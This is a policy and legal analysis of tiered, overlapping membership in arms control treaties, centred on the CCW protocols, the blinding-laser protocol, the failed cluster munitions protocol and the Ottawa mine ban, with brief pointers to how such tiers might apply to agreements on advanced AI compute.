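# Tiered membership in overlapping arms agreements, and its use for advanced AI

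## Treaties, consent and what a tier is

States often regulate a single weapon through several agreements, and a government may join some of them and decline the rest. For landmines, for example, Amended Protocol II to the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) restricts how armies may use mines and booby-traps. The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, or Ottawa Convention, covers only antipersonnel mines, which a person sets off by touching them or coming near. Its members give up these mines and destroy their stocks.

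India has accepted the protocol but has not joined the ban, though it attends meetings of the ban's members as an observer. In 2022 it told them that it wants antipersonnel mines eliminated eventually, but that the mines have a legitimate defensive role for now and that the protocol makes allowance for states with long and difficult borders. India reports that it has made all its antipersonnel mines detectable, and that it fences and marks the minefields its forces lay for defence. Human Rights Watch, in *Landmines* (2026), named India as one of five countries that appear to be actively producing or developing antipersonnel mines.

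It is hard to say whether a supporter of the ban should welcome India's position. The protocol may have brought some rules to an army that would otherwise have accepted none, but it may also have given India a respectable way to stop short of the ban. People who want international rules for autonomous weapons or advanced AI face the same problem before any treaty exists, and they could include such intermediate steps on purpose. Judging that idea requires knowing how a state takes on a treaty duty and what happens when it accepts some duties but not others.

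### How a state consents

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), in force since 1980, sets out the general rules for treaties. LegaCarta's database entry, *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, describes it as largely a codification of customary law, which arises from the settled practice of states. Its main rules therefore also apply to states that never joined it.

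Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a "third State", one that is not a party, unless that state consents. Article 35 adds that a third state takes on an obligation only if the parties intend this and the state accepts it expressly and in writing. Under Article 38, a treaty's rule can still bind states that have not consented to the treaty if the rule becomes customary international law. It would be hard to argue that the ban on antipersonnel mines binds India in this way, since Human Rights Watch counts 15 states outside the ban that produce the mines or reserve the option to do so.

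Consent usually comes in stages. If a treaty requires ratification, signing it does not yet bind a state to its terms. The IAEA's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* explains that signature shows a willingness to continue the treaty-making process and obliges the signatory not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose in the meantime. Ratification is the later act by which the signatory tells the other states that it consents to be bound. Years can pass between the two. The Marshall Islands was the last state to have signed the Mine Ban Treaty without ratifying it, and it ratified on 12 March 2025, according to Landmine Monitor (2025), the annual survey of the campaign against landmines. It became a state party, meaning a state that has consented to a treaty in force for it, only when the treaty entered into force for it on 1 September.

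A state that never signed a treaty can join it in one step, by accession. South Africa's foreign ministry, DIRCO, notes in its treaty glossary that accession has the same legal effect as ratification. Tonga joined by accession on 25 June 2025.

A state may also try to join on altered terms by making a reservation, a statement on signing or joining that excludes or changes the legal effect of particular provisions for that state. The Vienna Convention rules out reservations that are prohibited by the treaty being joined or incompatible with its object and purpose. Other parties may object to the rest, and a party that stays silent for twelve months is normally treated as having accepted. The effect is reciprocal. If one state excludes an inspection article and a second state accepts the reservation, neither owes the other inspections under that article, but the remaining parties' obligations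 to one another do not change.

A state normally withdraws from a treaty under the treaty's own exit clause or with the consent of all the parties. If there is no such clause, Article 56 allows withdrawal only if the parties intended to permit it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and the state must give at least twelve months' notice. Finland's recent exit from the Mine Ban Treaty shows the procedure in practice. According to *Government proposal on withdrawal from the Ottawa Convention submitted to Parliament* (2025), from Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs, the government began preparations on 1 April 2025 and sent its proposal to Parliament on 28 May; after Parliament consented, the decision fell to the President. Finland gave notice on 10 July, and the withdrawal took effect six months later, on 10 January 2026.

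Under Article 44, a state that withdraws from a treaty must withdraw from all of it, unless the treaty provides otherwise or the parties agree. It need not leave any other treaty. In *Finland's withdrawal from Ottawa Convention to take effect*, Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs stated that the country's other obligations under international law would continue. Finland is also a party to the CCW. Separate treaties therefore let a state leave a ban while remaining bound by other rules on the same weapon.

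Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland left the ban as well. Landmine Monitor counted 166 parties in 2025. Subtracting the five departures and adding Lebanon, which acceded on 1 May 2026 according to The Monitor's *Preliminary Casualty Data* (2026), gives 162, the same total Human Rights Watch reports. That figure includes Ukraine, which announced in July 2025 that it would "suspend the operation" of the treaty during its war with Russia. Arms Control Today's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* points out that the treaty has no provision for suspension and allows withdrawal only by countries not engaged in armed conflict. The Vienna Convention allows suspension on other grounds, including the consent of all the parties, a material breach by another party and, within narrow limits, a fundamental change of circumstances. Russia cannot have breached the ban, because it never joined. Human Rights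 Watch considers the suspension unlawful and Ukraine still fully bound. On that view, Ukraine has broken the treaty by making and using antipersonnel mines but is still a member, because membership depends on a state's obligations and not on whether it meets them.

### Tiers, nesting and overlap

A treaty family is a set of separate international instruments that deal with the same weapon or technology. Drawing on 21 interviews with diplomats and other specialists, Bennett (2025) concluded in *Evolution of Treaties* that arms control treaties are better understood as parts of a wider system than as isolated texts.

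A tier is a set of duties that a state can accept or decline separately from the other duties in the same family of agreements. The simplest way to create one is to write a new treaty. A tier can also sit inside an existing treaty, but under Article 17 of the Vienna Convention, consent to part of a treaty is effective only if the treaty permits it or the other contracting states agree. Drafters often give that permission through an optional protocol, which SPREP (2025), the Pacific islands' environment organisation, defines as adding rights and obligations to a treaty and requiring its own ratification.

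Tiers differ in strictness, meaning how much a state must change what it would otherwise do, and in breadth, meaning how many states belong and which ones. Strictness depends partly on which state is joining. A ban on mines would force India to redesign its border defences, but it changes very little for a country that has no mines and wants none. The stricter treaty also does not always cover everything the weaker one does. The Mine Ban Treaty has no rules on booby-traps, so a state that belongs only to that treaty has accepted more limits than India on mines but fewer on booby-traps.

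Partial membership means belonging to at least one tier of a family but not to all of them. For landmines, four states fill the four possible positions:

| State | Amended Protocol II (restrictions) | Mine Ban Treaty (ban) | Membership of the family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | Yes | Yes | Full |
| India | Yes | No | Partial |
| Marshall Islands | No | Yes | Partial |
| Iran | No | No | None |

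The positions come from three United Nations sources: *Siem Reap Angkor* (2025), a status report that lists the states outside the ban; a conference paper on the protocol; and *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW*, the membership list kept by the UN disarmament office (UNODA). The Marshall Islands and Iran are outside the CCW and therefore outside its protocols.

Let *S* be the set of states in the strict tier and *W* the set in the weak tier. Membership is nested when every state in *S* is also in *W*, and overlapping when each set has members that the other lacks. A single state that is in *S* but not in *W*, such as the Marshall Islands, is enough to break the nesting, and there are many such states. According to the lists from UNODA and the United Nations, Angola, Ethiopia, Indonesia and Kenya also belong to the ban but not to the CCW.

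When membership is nested, a state that leaves the strict tier still has the weak tier's duties. This isn't true of every state when the tiers only overlap, because some belong to the strict tier alone. If the Marshall Islands withdrew from the ban, for example, it would have no duties under either treaty.

### What members of different tiers owe each other

When successive treaties on the same subject have different members, Article 30 of the Vienna Convention determines which rules apply between any two states. Of the four states in the table, Austria and India share only the protocol, so it governs their mutual rights and obligations. Austria and the Marshall Islands share only the ban, so the ban governs theirs. India and the Marshall Islands share neither treaty and owe each other nothing under either. Both treaties apply between Austria and another state that belongs to both, but the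 earlier protocol applies only so far as it is compatible with the later ban.

Austria may not lay antipersonnel mines against India, even though the protocol governs relations between the two. Austria promised the other members of the ban that it would give up the weapon, whoever the enemy is. It can keep both treaties, because the protocol permits some uses of mines but requires none. The treaties would conflict if the weak tier *obliged* its members to do something the strict tier forbids, such as supplying one another with a technology. Article 30 would still settle which treaty governs each pair of states, but a state that broke one promise to keep the other would remain responsible for the breach.

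Article 41 allows a stricter group to form inside an existing treaty. Two or more parties may modify the treaty among themselves if the treaty provides for this. They may also do so if the treaty does not prohibit the change, and the change neither affects the other parties' rights and duties nor departs from a provision essential to the treaty's purpose as a whole. They must normally notify the other parties but do not need their permission. A government that blocks tougher rules for everyone therefore cannot always stop willing parties from adopting them among themselves.

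Amendments can split a membership too. Under Article 40, an amendment does not bind an existing party that declines it. The original and amended versions of Protocol II, for example, are separate tiers. By UNODA's count of March 2025, the original had 96 parties and the amended version had 107.

### Hard cases

Several arrangements look like tiers, and the definition has to sort them.

A reservation to one article does not create a tier. The reserving state chooses for itself which duties to decline, and the result may vary with each party that accepts or objects, so there is no common set of duties for other states to join. A treaty does create a tier if its own text marks out a part that any state may leave aside, because every state then has the same choice and one can list who took which option. An interpretative declaration is even further from creating a tier. It purports only to specify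 or clarify what a provision means, according to the International Law Commission, the UN's expert body on international law, as quoted by the Right to Education Initiative.

Non-binding declarations do not count either, though they can matter in practice. The United Nations status report records that Israel has renewed a moratorium on exporting antipersonnel mines since 1994 and that South Korea declared its own indefinite in 1997. Neither government owes this restraint to treaty partners, and either could end it alone. Such policies can end quickly. The Biden administration restricted American use of antipersonnel mines in 2022, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth later rescinded the policy with a memo dated 2 December, Arms Control Today reports. By contrast, Finland's withdrawal from a treaty took more than nine months from first preparations to legal effect.

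The Non-Proliferation Treaty is harder to classify because it has two levels of duty, allowing five members to have nuclear weapons and forbidding them to the rest. But the text assigns each state its level, so the treaty is a single tier with two unequal classes of member. Bennett found that a perceived breach of the "grand bargain" between the two classes comes up routinely in negotiations. Because states cannot choose their level, a non-nuclear state with that grievance can protest or leave but cannot move to the other class.

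The remaining kind of tier is assigned by a supplier. A government that exports a sensitive technology may sort foreign countries into groups and offer each group different terms, as in the trade in AI chips. These groups are not tiers of membership, because the supplier sets them under its own domestic law and can change them quickly, without the other countries' consent. A group becomes a tier of membership if the supplier offers its better terms to any state that gives a fixed set of binding undertakings in return.

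"Tier" has another meaning in arms control. Diplomats who discuss autonomous weapons, which select targets and apply force without further human intervention, often favour a "two-tier approach". Laura Bruun of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute explains that this means prohibiting some of these weapons and uses, and placing limits and requirements on all the others. Tiers in this sense divide weapons and their uses rather than member states. Bruun lists both Amended Protocol II and the Mine Ban Treaty as two-tiered instruments, since each combines prohibitions with other requirements. A state that joins either one accepts both kinds of rule. A two-tier treaty on autonomous weapons would therefore have only one tier of membership, unless states could accept the limits and requirements without the prohibitions, or the reverse.

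Agreements on advanced AI would attach duties to something less tangible than a mine. Often this would be compute, the computing power that developers use to train or run AI systems. Developers measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. In a training run, developers fit a model to data, which can occupy thousands of chips for weeks. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so the term covers different models as developers release better ones.

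## Optional protocols inside one convention: the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons

Amended Protocol II, the set of mine restrictions that India accepted, is one of several protocols attached to the CCW, which is a framework convention. In *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1996), Louise Doswald-Beck, then a senior lawyer at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), explains that the convention contains technical provisions, such as when the rules apply and how states can amend them, while the protocols contain the rules on particular weapons. A state that joined the convention alone would have promised very little, so the drafters made every new member choose some protocols as well.

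### The convention and its protocols

Negotiators adopted the convention and its first three protocols in Geneva on 10 October 1980. States added a protocol on blinding lasers in 1995 and one on explosive remnants of war in 2003. They amended the mines protocol in 1996 and the convention's first article in 2001. The party numbers below are UNODA's counts as of 18 March 2025.

| Instrument | Adopted | Subject | Parties |
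|---|---|---|---|
| Convention | 1980 | General rules | 128 |
| Amended Article 1 | 2001 | Extends the convention and its protocols to civil wars | 90 |
| Protocol I | 1980 | Weapons that injure mainly by fragments X-rays cannot detect | 121 |
| Protocol II | 1980 | Mines and booby-traps | 96 |
| Amended Protocol II | 1996 | Mines and booby-traps, with tighter rules | 107 |
| Protocol III | 1980 | Incendiary weapons | 117 |
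| Protocol IV | 1995 | Blinding laser weapons | 111 |
| Protocol V | 2003 | Clearing unexploded and abandoned munitions after a war | 99 |

Most of these protocols cover different weapons, so a state that accepts one and refuses another has not chosen weaker limits on the same weapon. Each of the two amendments comes closer to creating a weak tier and a strict one, because some states have kept the unamended text. By this count, 38 parties to the convention have not accepted the extension to civil wars.

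Article 4 of the United Nations' *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (1980) lets a state choose which protocols to accept, as long as it accepts "any two or more" when it joins. A week before the conference ended, several delegations proposed this minimum and others called it unacceptable, according to the United Nations' *Report of the Conference Working Group on a General Treaty* (1980).

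The minimum is easy to meet, because any two protocols count and some are much less strict than others. The United States joined in March 1995 with Protocols I and II. Its government had told the Senate the year before that Protocol I, the ban on undetectable fragments, "in no way constrains U.S. military options", in a letter that Kaye and Solomon (2002) quote in *The Second Review Conference of the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*.

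A state can add protocols at any time by notifying the depositary, the UN Secretary-General, and some wait years to do so. According to the status record for the United Nations' *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons*, France accepted the incendiary weapons protocol in July 2002 and the United States in January 2009, each about fourteen years after joining the convention. When it accepted, the United States reserved the right to use incendiary weapons against military targets among concentrations of civilians if it judges that they would cause fewer casualties or less collateral damage than the alternatives.

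Each later protocol also needs separate consent and has its own date of entry into force. It enters into force six months after twenty states have accepted it, and six months after notification for any state that accepts later. Ireland consented to the laser protocol on 27 March 1997, but the protocol took effect for Ireland only on 30 July 1998 (Department of Foreign Affairs, Ireland, *Additional Protocol to the Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions*, 2009), because too few other states had accepted it before then. The United Kingdom had still not ratified Protocol V when the government put the text before Parliament in 2023, twenty years after its adoption (UK Government, *Protocol on Explosive Remnants of War*, 2023). UNODA's state-by-state table of June 2024 lists the United Kingdom as a party.

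Under Article 9, a state may also denounce a single protocol and keep the rest, but denouncing the convention ends its membership of every protocol. Either denunciation takes effect after a year, though a state that is at war when the year runs out keeps its obligations until the war or occupation ends. A state must accept at least two protocols to join, but Article 9 has no rule requiring it to keep two.

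### Two states that chose from the list

Israel joined in March 1995. According to UNODA's table, by June 2024 it had accepted the protocols on fragments and blinding lasers and both versions of the mines protocol, but not the protocols on incendiary weapons and explosive remnants or the extension to civil wars. The last omission matters less than it appears to, because Israel declared on joining that it would also apply the convention and its chosen protocols to internal conflicts.

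When South Korea joined the CCW in May 2001, it accepted only the minimum number of protocols, the one on fragments and the amended one on mines. It later accepted the protocol on explosive remnants and the extension of the convention to civil wars. As of June 2024, it had not accepted the protocols on incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, so it had no duty under the CCW concerning either weapon. Cuba had accepted only the original mines protocol and South Korea only the amended one, so the two countries had no version in common.

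### Which rules apply in a war

With so many combinations, two enemies will often have accepted different protocols. Article 7 of the convention deals with this in four paragraphs.

Under the first paragraph, states that have accepted a protocol must still follow it towards one another, even when one side in the war has not accepted it. Without this paragraph, a government could argue that one non-member's entry into the war had released everyone from the protocol.

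The second paragraph requires the parties to apply the convention or the relevant protocol towards a state that is not bound by it, if that state "accepts and applies" it and notifies the depositary. The third requires the depositary to pass the notification on immediately.

The fourth extends the system to armed movements representing peoples who fight colonial domination, alien occupation or racist regimes. Such a movement can undertake to apply the convention and its protocols, and both sides then have the same obligations. Israel and Türkiye excluded this whole paragraph, the United States excluded half of it, and Britain said it would not consider itself bound by a movement's declaration unless Britain had expressly recognised the movement as genuine.

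Suppose three states have joined the convention. State A has accepted Protocols I (fragments), III (incendiary weapons) and IV (blinding lasers). State B has accepted I and III, and State C has accepted I and IV. All three then go to war with one another.

| Pair | Protocols that apply between them | Protocols that do not |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | I (fragments), III (incendiary weapons) | IV (blinding lasers) |
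| A and C | I (fragments), IV (blinding lasers) | III (incendiary weapons) |
| B and C | I (fragments) | III and IV |

Under the first paragraph, A and B remain bound by the incendiary weapons protocol even though C refused it. The laser protocol, however, does not protect B's soldiers from either enemy. If B announces during the war that it accepts and applies that protocol, and notifies the depositary, A and C must observe it towards B, and the laser rules then apply between all three pairs. B does not have to wait six months, as it would after an ordinary acceptance.

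A gap in the table does not make a weapon lawful. Article 2 of the convention preserves every other duty under the laws of war, including the general rule against weapons that cause unnecessary suffering. Some protocol duties also apply regardless of who the enemy is. Even if A and B were allies, A could not give B blinding lasers, because Legal Tools' *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) prohibits transfer to "any State or non-State entity".

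On the wording of Article 7, a party's duties in battle depend on what its enemy has accepted. Members of the Mine Ban Treaty, by contrast, gave up antipersonnel mines no matter whom they fight. An army might follow its strictest rules against every enemy because it is awkward to train soldiers in several sets of rules, but Article 7 does not require this.

### How consensus limits a protocol

A majority of the parties, and at least eighteen of them, must agree to call a conference on a new protocol. Adopting the protocol is much harder, because it requires consensus, meaning that no participating state objects. Under Article 8, states adopt new protocols "in the same manner as this Convention", which they adopted by consensus, according to an ICRC text reproduced by lagen.nu. All states are also invited to participate fully in negotiating new protocols, so on a plain reading of Article 8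 even a country outside the convention could object.

This rule is an odd fit for optional protocols, because a government that dislikes a protocol can avoid its duties by not joining. Objecting only stops other states from adopting those duties under the convention. A government may still want to stop them, because a rule that most countries accept can stigmatize a weapon and may in time become customary law.

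The Lieber Institute's *How Lessons Learned from the CCW Can Help Guide the Regulation* (2026), by the legal consultant Natalie Nunn, argues that a forum that needs unanimity can become a "regulatory ceiling", where the most reluctant states decide how far any rule goes. The mines negotiations support her argument, since governments that wanted a ban had to write it elsewhere. But states that want stricter rules can also object. In 2000, during preparations for the next review conference, the United States proposed requiring self-destructing antipersonnel mines to work more reliably. Kaye and Solomon, who were both US officials, report that mine-using states objected, and so did some members of the Mine Ban Treaty, because those members thought tighter rules for the mines were inconsistent with their goal of abolishing them.

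Consensus affects procedure as well as content. The United Nations (2025) mandate for the CCW's expert group on autonomous weapons requires the group to conduct its work and adopt its report by consensus. *CCW Report* (2025), published by Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that monitors the meetings, describes states blocking substantive debate at past meetings by refusing to confirm the rules of procedure.

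### Blinding lasers: a protocol that succeeded

The laser protocol is the convention's best-known success. Sweden and Switzerland first raised the subject at a Red Cross conference in 1986, where they proposed a resolution declaring the use of lasers against people illegal. A few states interested in the weapons opposed it, and Doswald-Beck writes that most of the others thought such weapons were science fiction. The ICRC then held four meetings of experts between 1989 and 1991. At one meeting, the experts compared battlefield injuries, because opponents of regulation argued that being blinded was better than being killed.

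When states agreed to hold a review conference on mines, Sweden pressed for permission to discuss a new protocol there too. By January 1995, 25 countries supported one. The United States was the only delegation to oppose having one at all, but its objection was enough to block the protocol because decisions required consensus.

Two laser weapons then came close to sale or manufacture, and governments that had thought the problem remote took more interest. A Chinese company advertised a portable laser that could "injure or dizzy" an enemy's eyes, and the US Army was preparing to buy a rifle-mounted system that could blind permanently at up to a kilometre. Human Rights Watch published a report on the American programmes in May, and 51 members of Congress wrote to the Defense Secretary in July. On 1 September, three weeks before the conference opened in Vienna, the Pentagon announced that it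 would prohibit lasers specifically designed to blind and would support negotiations. Arkin (1995), in *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*, called the announcement a reversal of a 22-year-old policy. The conference adopted the protocol on 13 October.

The negotiators narrowed the protocol to win American consent. The ICRC had proposed to prohibit blinding as a method of warfare, whatever the weapon. The protocol instead prohibits lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, a phrase taken from the Pentagon's announcement. Delegations disagreed about what the phrase meant. The French delegation understood "specifically" as "exclusively", which would have exempted any laser that also had another purpose. At the ICRC's urging, the negotiators added that the ban covers a weapon even if blinding is only one of its combat functions.

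The second article changed more. An earlier draft had prohibited the use of laser beams to blind people. Britain and the United States objected that soldiers who used lasers to measure distances or mark targets might blind someone by accident and face war crimes charges. The final text requires states to take "all feasible precautions" against blinding, including training. Doswald-Beck notes that most states would have accepted a ban on blinding with lasers as a method of warfare, so the consensus rule produced a weaker duty here than the majority wanted.

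The ban on transfers survived despite several sceptical delegations. Austria argued that without it, a member might supply the weapon to a state that had not joined. A ban on production was left out. Ten states wanted it, but four spoke against it, arguing that it would need verification, which there was no time to negotiate.

Doswald-Beck calls the protocol the first ban since 1868 on a weapon not yet used in battle, and reports that the US Army cancelled its rifle-mounted laser. The cancellation is good evidence that the campaign changed American plans, but weaker evidence for the convention's method, because the decisive change came in Washington before the negotiators met. It also helped that few armies had blinding lasers to give up, and that the text still allowed ordinary military lasers.

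### Cluster munitions: a protocol that failed

Countries already held large stockpiles of cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over an area, when the CCW parties began to negotiate. Norway had started separate talks towards a ban. *Cluster munitions and the CCW*, by the campaign group Article 36, says that the United States reacted in 2007 by dropping its opposition to a CCW negotiation and calling for one. Norway's talks produced the Convention on Cluster Munitions in 2008, while the CCW talks made little progress until 2010, when a new chair proposed prohibiting certain munitions made before 1980.

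The draft that reached the review conference in November 2011 would have required states to destroy all cluster munitions produced before 1980. It would have allowed later ones if they had a failure rate of 1 percent or less or a single safeguard mechanism, according to The Christian Century's *Humanitarian concerns stall cluster bomb accord*. The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel backed the draft.

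The draft was strict for some of the countries concerned. The Arms Control Association reported that Russia and Ukraine said the 1980 rule would cover large parts of their stocks, and that Pakistan, another producer, called the date "arbitrary". States that had joined the ban judged the draft differently, because they had already given up the weapons it would have permitted. The association's *CCW Review Conference Fails to Reach Consensus on Weak Cluster Munitions Protocol* counted a majority of the CCW's parties, 76 of 119, as members of the ban, which left 43 that could have taken on new limits.

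Those 43 were the main argument for the draft. Ireland had joined the ban, but its government told parliament (Oireachtas, 2012) that it saw value in strong, binding commitments for states not yet able to join, if the new text was compatible with the ban and complemented it. On the last day, the United States and France offered changes. More than 50 states replied that the text still did not prohibit use of the weapon, had too little humanitarian value and lacked consensus. Human Rights Watch welcomed the rejection in *Cluster Bombs* (2011) as the defeat of an attempt to weaken the ban.

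Supporters of the draft had suggested that the states blocking it would be to blame for future civilian deaths. According to the United Nations summary record, one delegation replied that some of those states had already renounced cluster munitions and that there had never been consensus on the text. Article 36's *CCW Review Conference ends with rejection of US-backed proposal for Protocol* reported that the conference ended without a mandate for further work on these weapons.

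In 1995 the governments that wanted a stricter laser protocol accepted the compromise because refusing it would have left them with no protocol on lasers. In 2011 the objectors to the draft protocol on cluster munitions already had a treaty they preferred. This probably explains much of the difference in outcome, though the weapons differed as well. The cluster munitions draft would have required states to destroy existing stocks and would have approved the use of newer ones.

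### Verification, enforcement and the major powers

The 1980 convention has no article on verification, the means by which parties check that others keep their commitments. It provides for no inspectors, no body to investigate alleged violations and no penalties for breaches. Article 6 requires governments to teach the rules to their armed forces, but beyond that the convention largely relies on each state to ensure its own compliance.

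To fill this gap, Belgium, France, West Germany, Ireland and the Netherlands proposed a committee of experts to examine alleged breaches. Several delegations supported it, but others said they had received the proposal too recently to give an opinion, and the working group reached no agreement. In 1995 Austria proposed a milder article for the laser protocol, which would have required parties to consult and cooperate over compliance problems. India strongly supported it, but Doswald-Beck says the negotiators ran out of time. States now report annually on their own compliance, and UNODA's documents for the 2025 meeting of the parties include an analysis of these reports. Self-reporting can show whether a government has changed its manuals and training, but it is much less likely to reveal a violation that the government wants to hide.

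One defence of this arrangement is that intrusive checks would have kept the major military powers out, and that their membership is worth more than the checks. The negotiating record contains part of this argument. In 1980, some delegations argued that the convention's effectiveness depended most on the participation of "militarily significant States", above all the five permanent members of the Security Council. Others objected to giving those five any special status, and the final preamble mentions only militarily significant states. At the close, Italy said the conference had probably achieved all that was feasible.

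The membership record supports the defence well. UNODA's 2024 table shows that China, France, India, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States have accepted every protocol and the extension to civil wars. Israel and Pakistan are parties to most of the protocols. Participation is less complete among smaller military powers. Iran, North Korea and Syria have never joined, and Egypt signed on the first possible day in 1981 but has not ratified.

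It is less clear that weak verification brought the major powers in, because three of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council said publicly that they wanted more verification than they got. France co-sponsored the proposal for a committee of experts. The United States declared on signing that it had strongly supported special procedures for compliance, and China complained that the lack of supervision or verification weakened the convention's "binding force". However, such statements are easy to make once the proposal has failed, and the working group's report does not name the delegations that held back.

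## Strict bans beside a weaker protocol: landmines and cluster munitions

When the CCW's parties finished amending the mines protocol on 3 May 1996, more than 40 states already wanted to ban antipersonnel mines outright. The conference worked by consensus and could not agree on a ban. UNODA's *CCW Amended Protocol II* attributes the separate Mine Ban Treaty to that failure. The amended protocol took effect on 3 December 1998 and the Mine Ban Treaty on 1 March 1999.

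### The two mine treaties, duty by duty

The ban goes further than the protocol on each of the main duties.

| Duty | Amended Protocol II | Mine Ban Treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Allowed, but never against civilians or indiscriminately | Forbidden in all circumstances |
| Detectability | Each mine must give a detector the same signal as 8 grams of iron or more | No standard, because members may use no mines |
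| Self-destruction | Required for scattered mines, and for hand-laid mines outside guarded areas | No standard; self-destructing mines are illegal too |
| Stockpiles | No limit | Destroy within four years |
| Production | No ban | Forbidden |
| Transfer | No mines whose use the protocol prohibits; none to non-state groups; none to states outside the protocol unless they agree to apply it | Forbidden, except for destruction or for training in clearance |
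| Clearance | Without delay after active hostilities, with no fixed deadline | Within ten years |

A country that cannot clear its minefields in time may ask the other members of the ban for a renewable extension of up to ten years, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Ottawa Convention*.

The protocol's Technical Annex contains the numerical limits. Mines made after 1 January 1997 must have the detectable metal built in, but an army may attach it to older mines before laying them. For mines scattered by aircraft or artillery, no more than 10 percent may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each of these mines also needs a back-up that disables it, so that no more than one in 1,000 still works after 120 days. If an army scatters 10,000 mines that barely meet the standard, 1,000 will not have destroyed themselves after 30 days, and ten will still be able to kill someone after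 120 days.

Hand-laid mines must meet the same limits unless the army puts them in a marked area, guards it, and keeps civilians out with a fence or other barrier. Mines inside such an area may remain active indefinitely. The army must clear them before abandoning the area, unless another state's forces take over responsibility or enemy action drives the army out. This exception matters a great deal to countries such as India that want permanent minefields along a border.

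States could also postpone some of these limits until December 2007, nine years after the protocol took effect. China and Belarus did so, according to the United Nations' depositary record, *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines, Booby-Traps*. Hungary declined the extra time and announced that it would destroy its entire stock of antipersonnel mines by the end of 2000.

The ban and the protocol also define anti-personnel mines differently. The protocol covers mines "primarily" designed to explode when a person comes near or touches them, and critics feared that a producer could avoid the rules by claiming another main purpose. Germany and more than 20 other delegations declared that the word served only to exempt anti-vehicle mines with anti-handling devices, which go off when someone tampers with the mine. *An international ban on anti-personnel mines* (Maslen and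 Herby, 1998) reports that the drafters of the ban deleted "primarily" and wrote the exemption into the text.

Bryden (2010), in *Examining the effectiveness of international landmine regimes*, found that the usual account praised the ban and dismissed the protocol as ineffective, while some people who worked on mine clearance doubted that either treaty did much to relieve suffering. Still, Human Rights Watch (2026) reports that 94 countries have finished destroying their stocks under the ban, more than 55 million mines in all. The protocol has no comparable figure because it never required its members to destroy stocks.

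### How supporters of a ban left the consensus forum

Canada invited governments that favoured a ban to Ottawa in October 1996. When the meeting ended, its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, called on all governments to return before the end of 1997 to sign a treaty. Maslen and Herby, who later attended the treaty negotiations on behalf of the ICRC, write that the appeal surprised the governments present. Only about 50 governments had publicly supported a comprehensive ban, and many people thought the amended protocol was the strictest agreement they could get.

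Austria circulated a draft within weeks. Representatives of 111 governments discussed it in Vienna in February 1997, and 121 countries attended a meeting on verification in Bonn in April. Some wanted detailed checks like those in disarmament treaties. Others agreed with the ICRC, which favoured as much verification as possible but urged governments not to let the question delay the ban. The final treaty lets members ask one another for explanations and send a fact-finding mission, but it has no permanent inspection body.

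In June, 156 states attended a conference in Brussels, and 97 of them signed a declaration listing the essential elements of a ban. Only states that had formally supported the declaration could vote at the final negotiation in Oslo that September. The rest could attend as observers, as could the ICRC and the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a coalition of non-governmental groups. If consensus proved impossible, a two-thirds majority could decide, so no government could block the treaty alone. Under the CCW, by contrast, any participating government can block a protocol without ever supporting its aim.

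The United States asked for two exceptions, one for antipersonnel mines packaged with other munitions and one that would have covered Korea. The other delegations rejected both. They also rejected another state's proposal to let members use mines "under exceptional circumstances" for their national security, because they felt it would undermine the whole treaty. The conference adopted the ban on 18 September 1997, and 121 governments signed it in Ottawa that December, by Maslen and Herby's count. The method produced a strict text quickly, but it left out the United States, which had wanted to join on easier terms.

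Norway used much the same method for cluster munitions. At a conference in Oslo in February 2007, 46 states committed to concluding a treaty by the end of 2008 that would prohibit cluster munitions causing "unacceptable harm to civilians". Further meetings followed in Lima, Vienna and Wellington. Supporters adopted another declaration in Wellington, and governments had to endorse it to take full part in the final negotiation in Dublin in May 2008. The Dublin rules again allowed a two-thirds vote if consensus failed, but 107 states adopted the text without a vote. The Cluster Munition Coalition, an alliance of campaign groups that included survivors, lobbied delegations throughout.

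The phrase "unacceptable harm" left open whether a ban would cover every cluster munition. The negotiators exempted only weapons that carry fewer than ten submunitions, each of which must weigh more than 4 kilograms, be able to find and engage a single target, and have electronic mechanisms to destroy and deactivate itself. The GICHD, a demining centre in Geneva, describes the result as a total ban on use, stockpiling, production and transfer, with deadlines for destroying stocks and clearing land. The CCW's draft protocol on cluster munitions failed in 2011, so this ban, unlike the one on mines, has no weaker counterpart.

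### Who belongs to which mine treaty

The mine ban had 162 parties in November 2026. The amended protocol had 106 in the depositary's copy of September 2025. The totals below cover 197 states (the 193 UN members plus the Holy See, Palestine, the Cook Islands and Niue). They come from comparing that copy with the United Nations' *Convention on the Prohibition of the Use, Stockpiling, Production and Transfer* and adjusting for states that later joined or left.

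| Position | Start of 2025 | November 2026 | Examples in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both treaties | 96 | 92 | Austria, Germany, Japan, Ukraine |
| Protocol only | 10 | 14 | China, Estonia, Finland, Georgia, India, Israel, Latvia, Lithuania, Morocco, Pakistan, Poland, Russia, South Korea, United States (complete list) |
| Ban only | 68 | 70 | Angola, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Marshall Islands |
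| Neither | 23 | 21 | Egypt, Iran, Myanmar, North Korea |

A later list of the protocol's parties, the Dutch government's *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines, Booby-Traps*, has 107 names as of August 2026. Unlike the depositary's copy, it includes Burundi and Trinidad and Tobago but not Iraq. All three belong to the ban, so the differences could shift a state or two between the "both" and "ban only" rows but do not affect the other two.

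The two memberships therefore overlap, but neither contains the other. About 43 percent of the ban's members have not accepted the protocol, even though it requires much less of an army that has given up antipersonnel mines. Like the Marshall Islands, these 70 states have no weaker mine agreement that would bind them without the ban, except for any that kept the original mines protocol of 1980.

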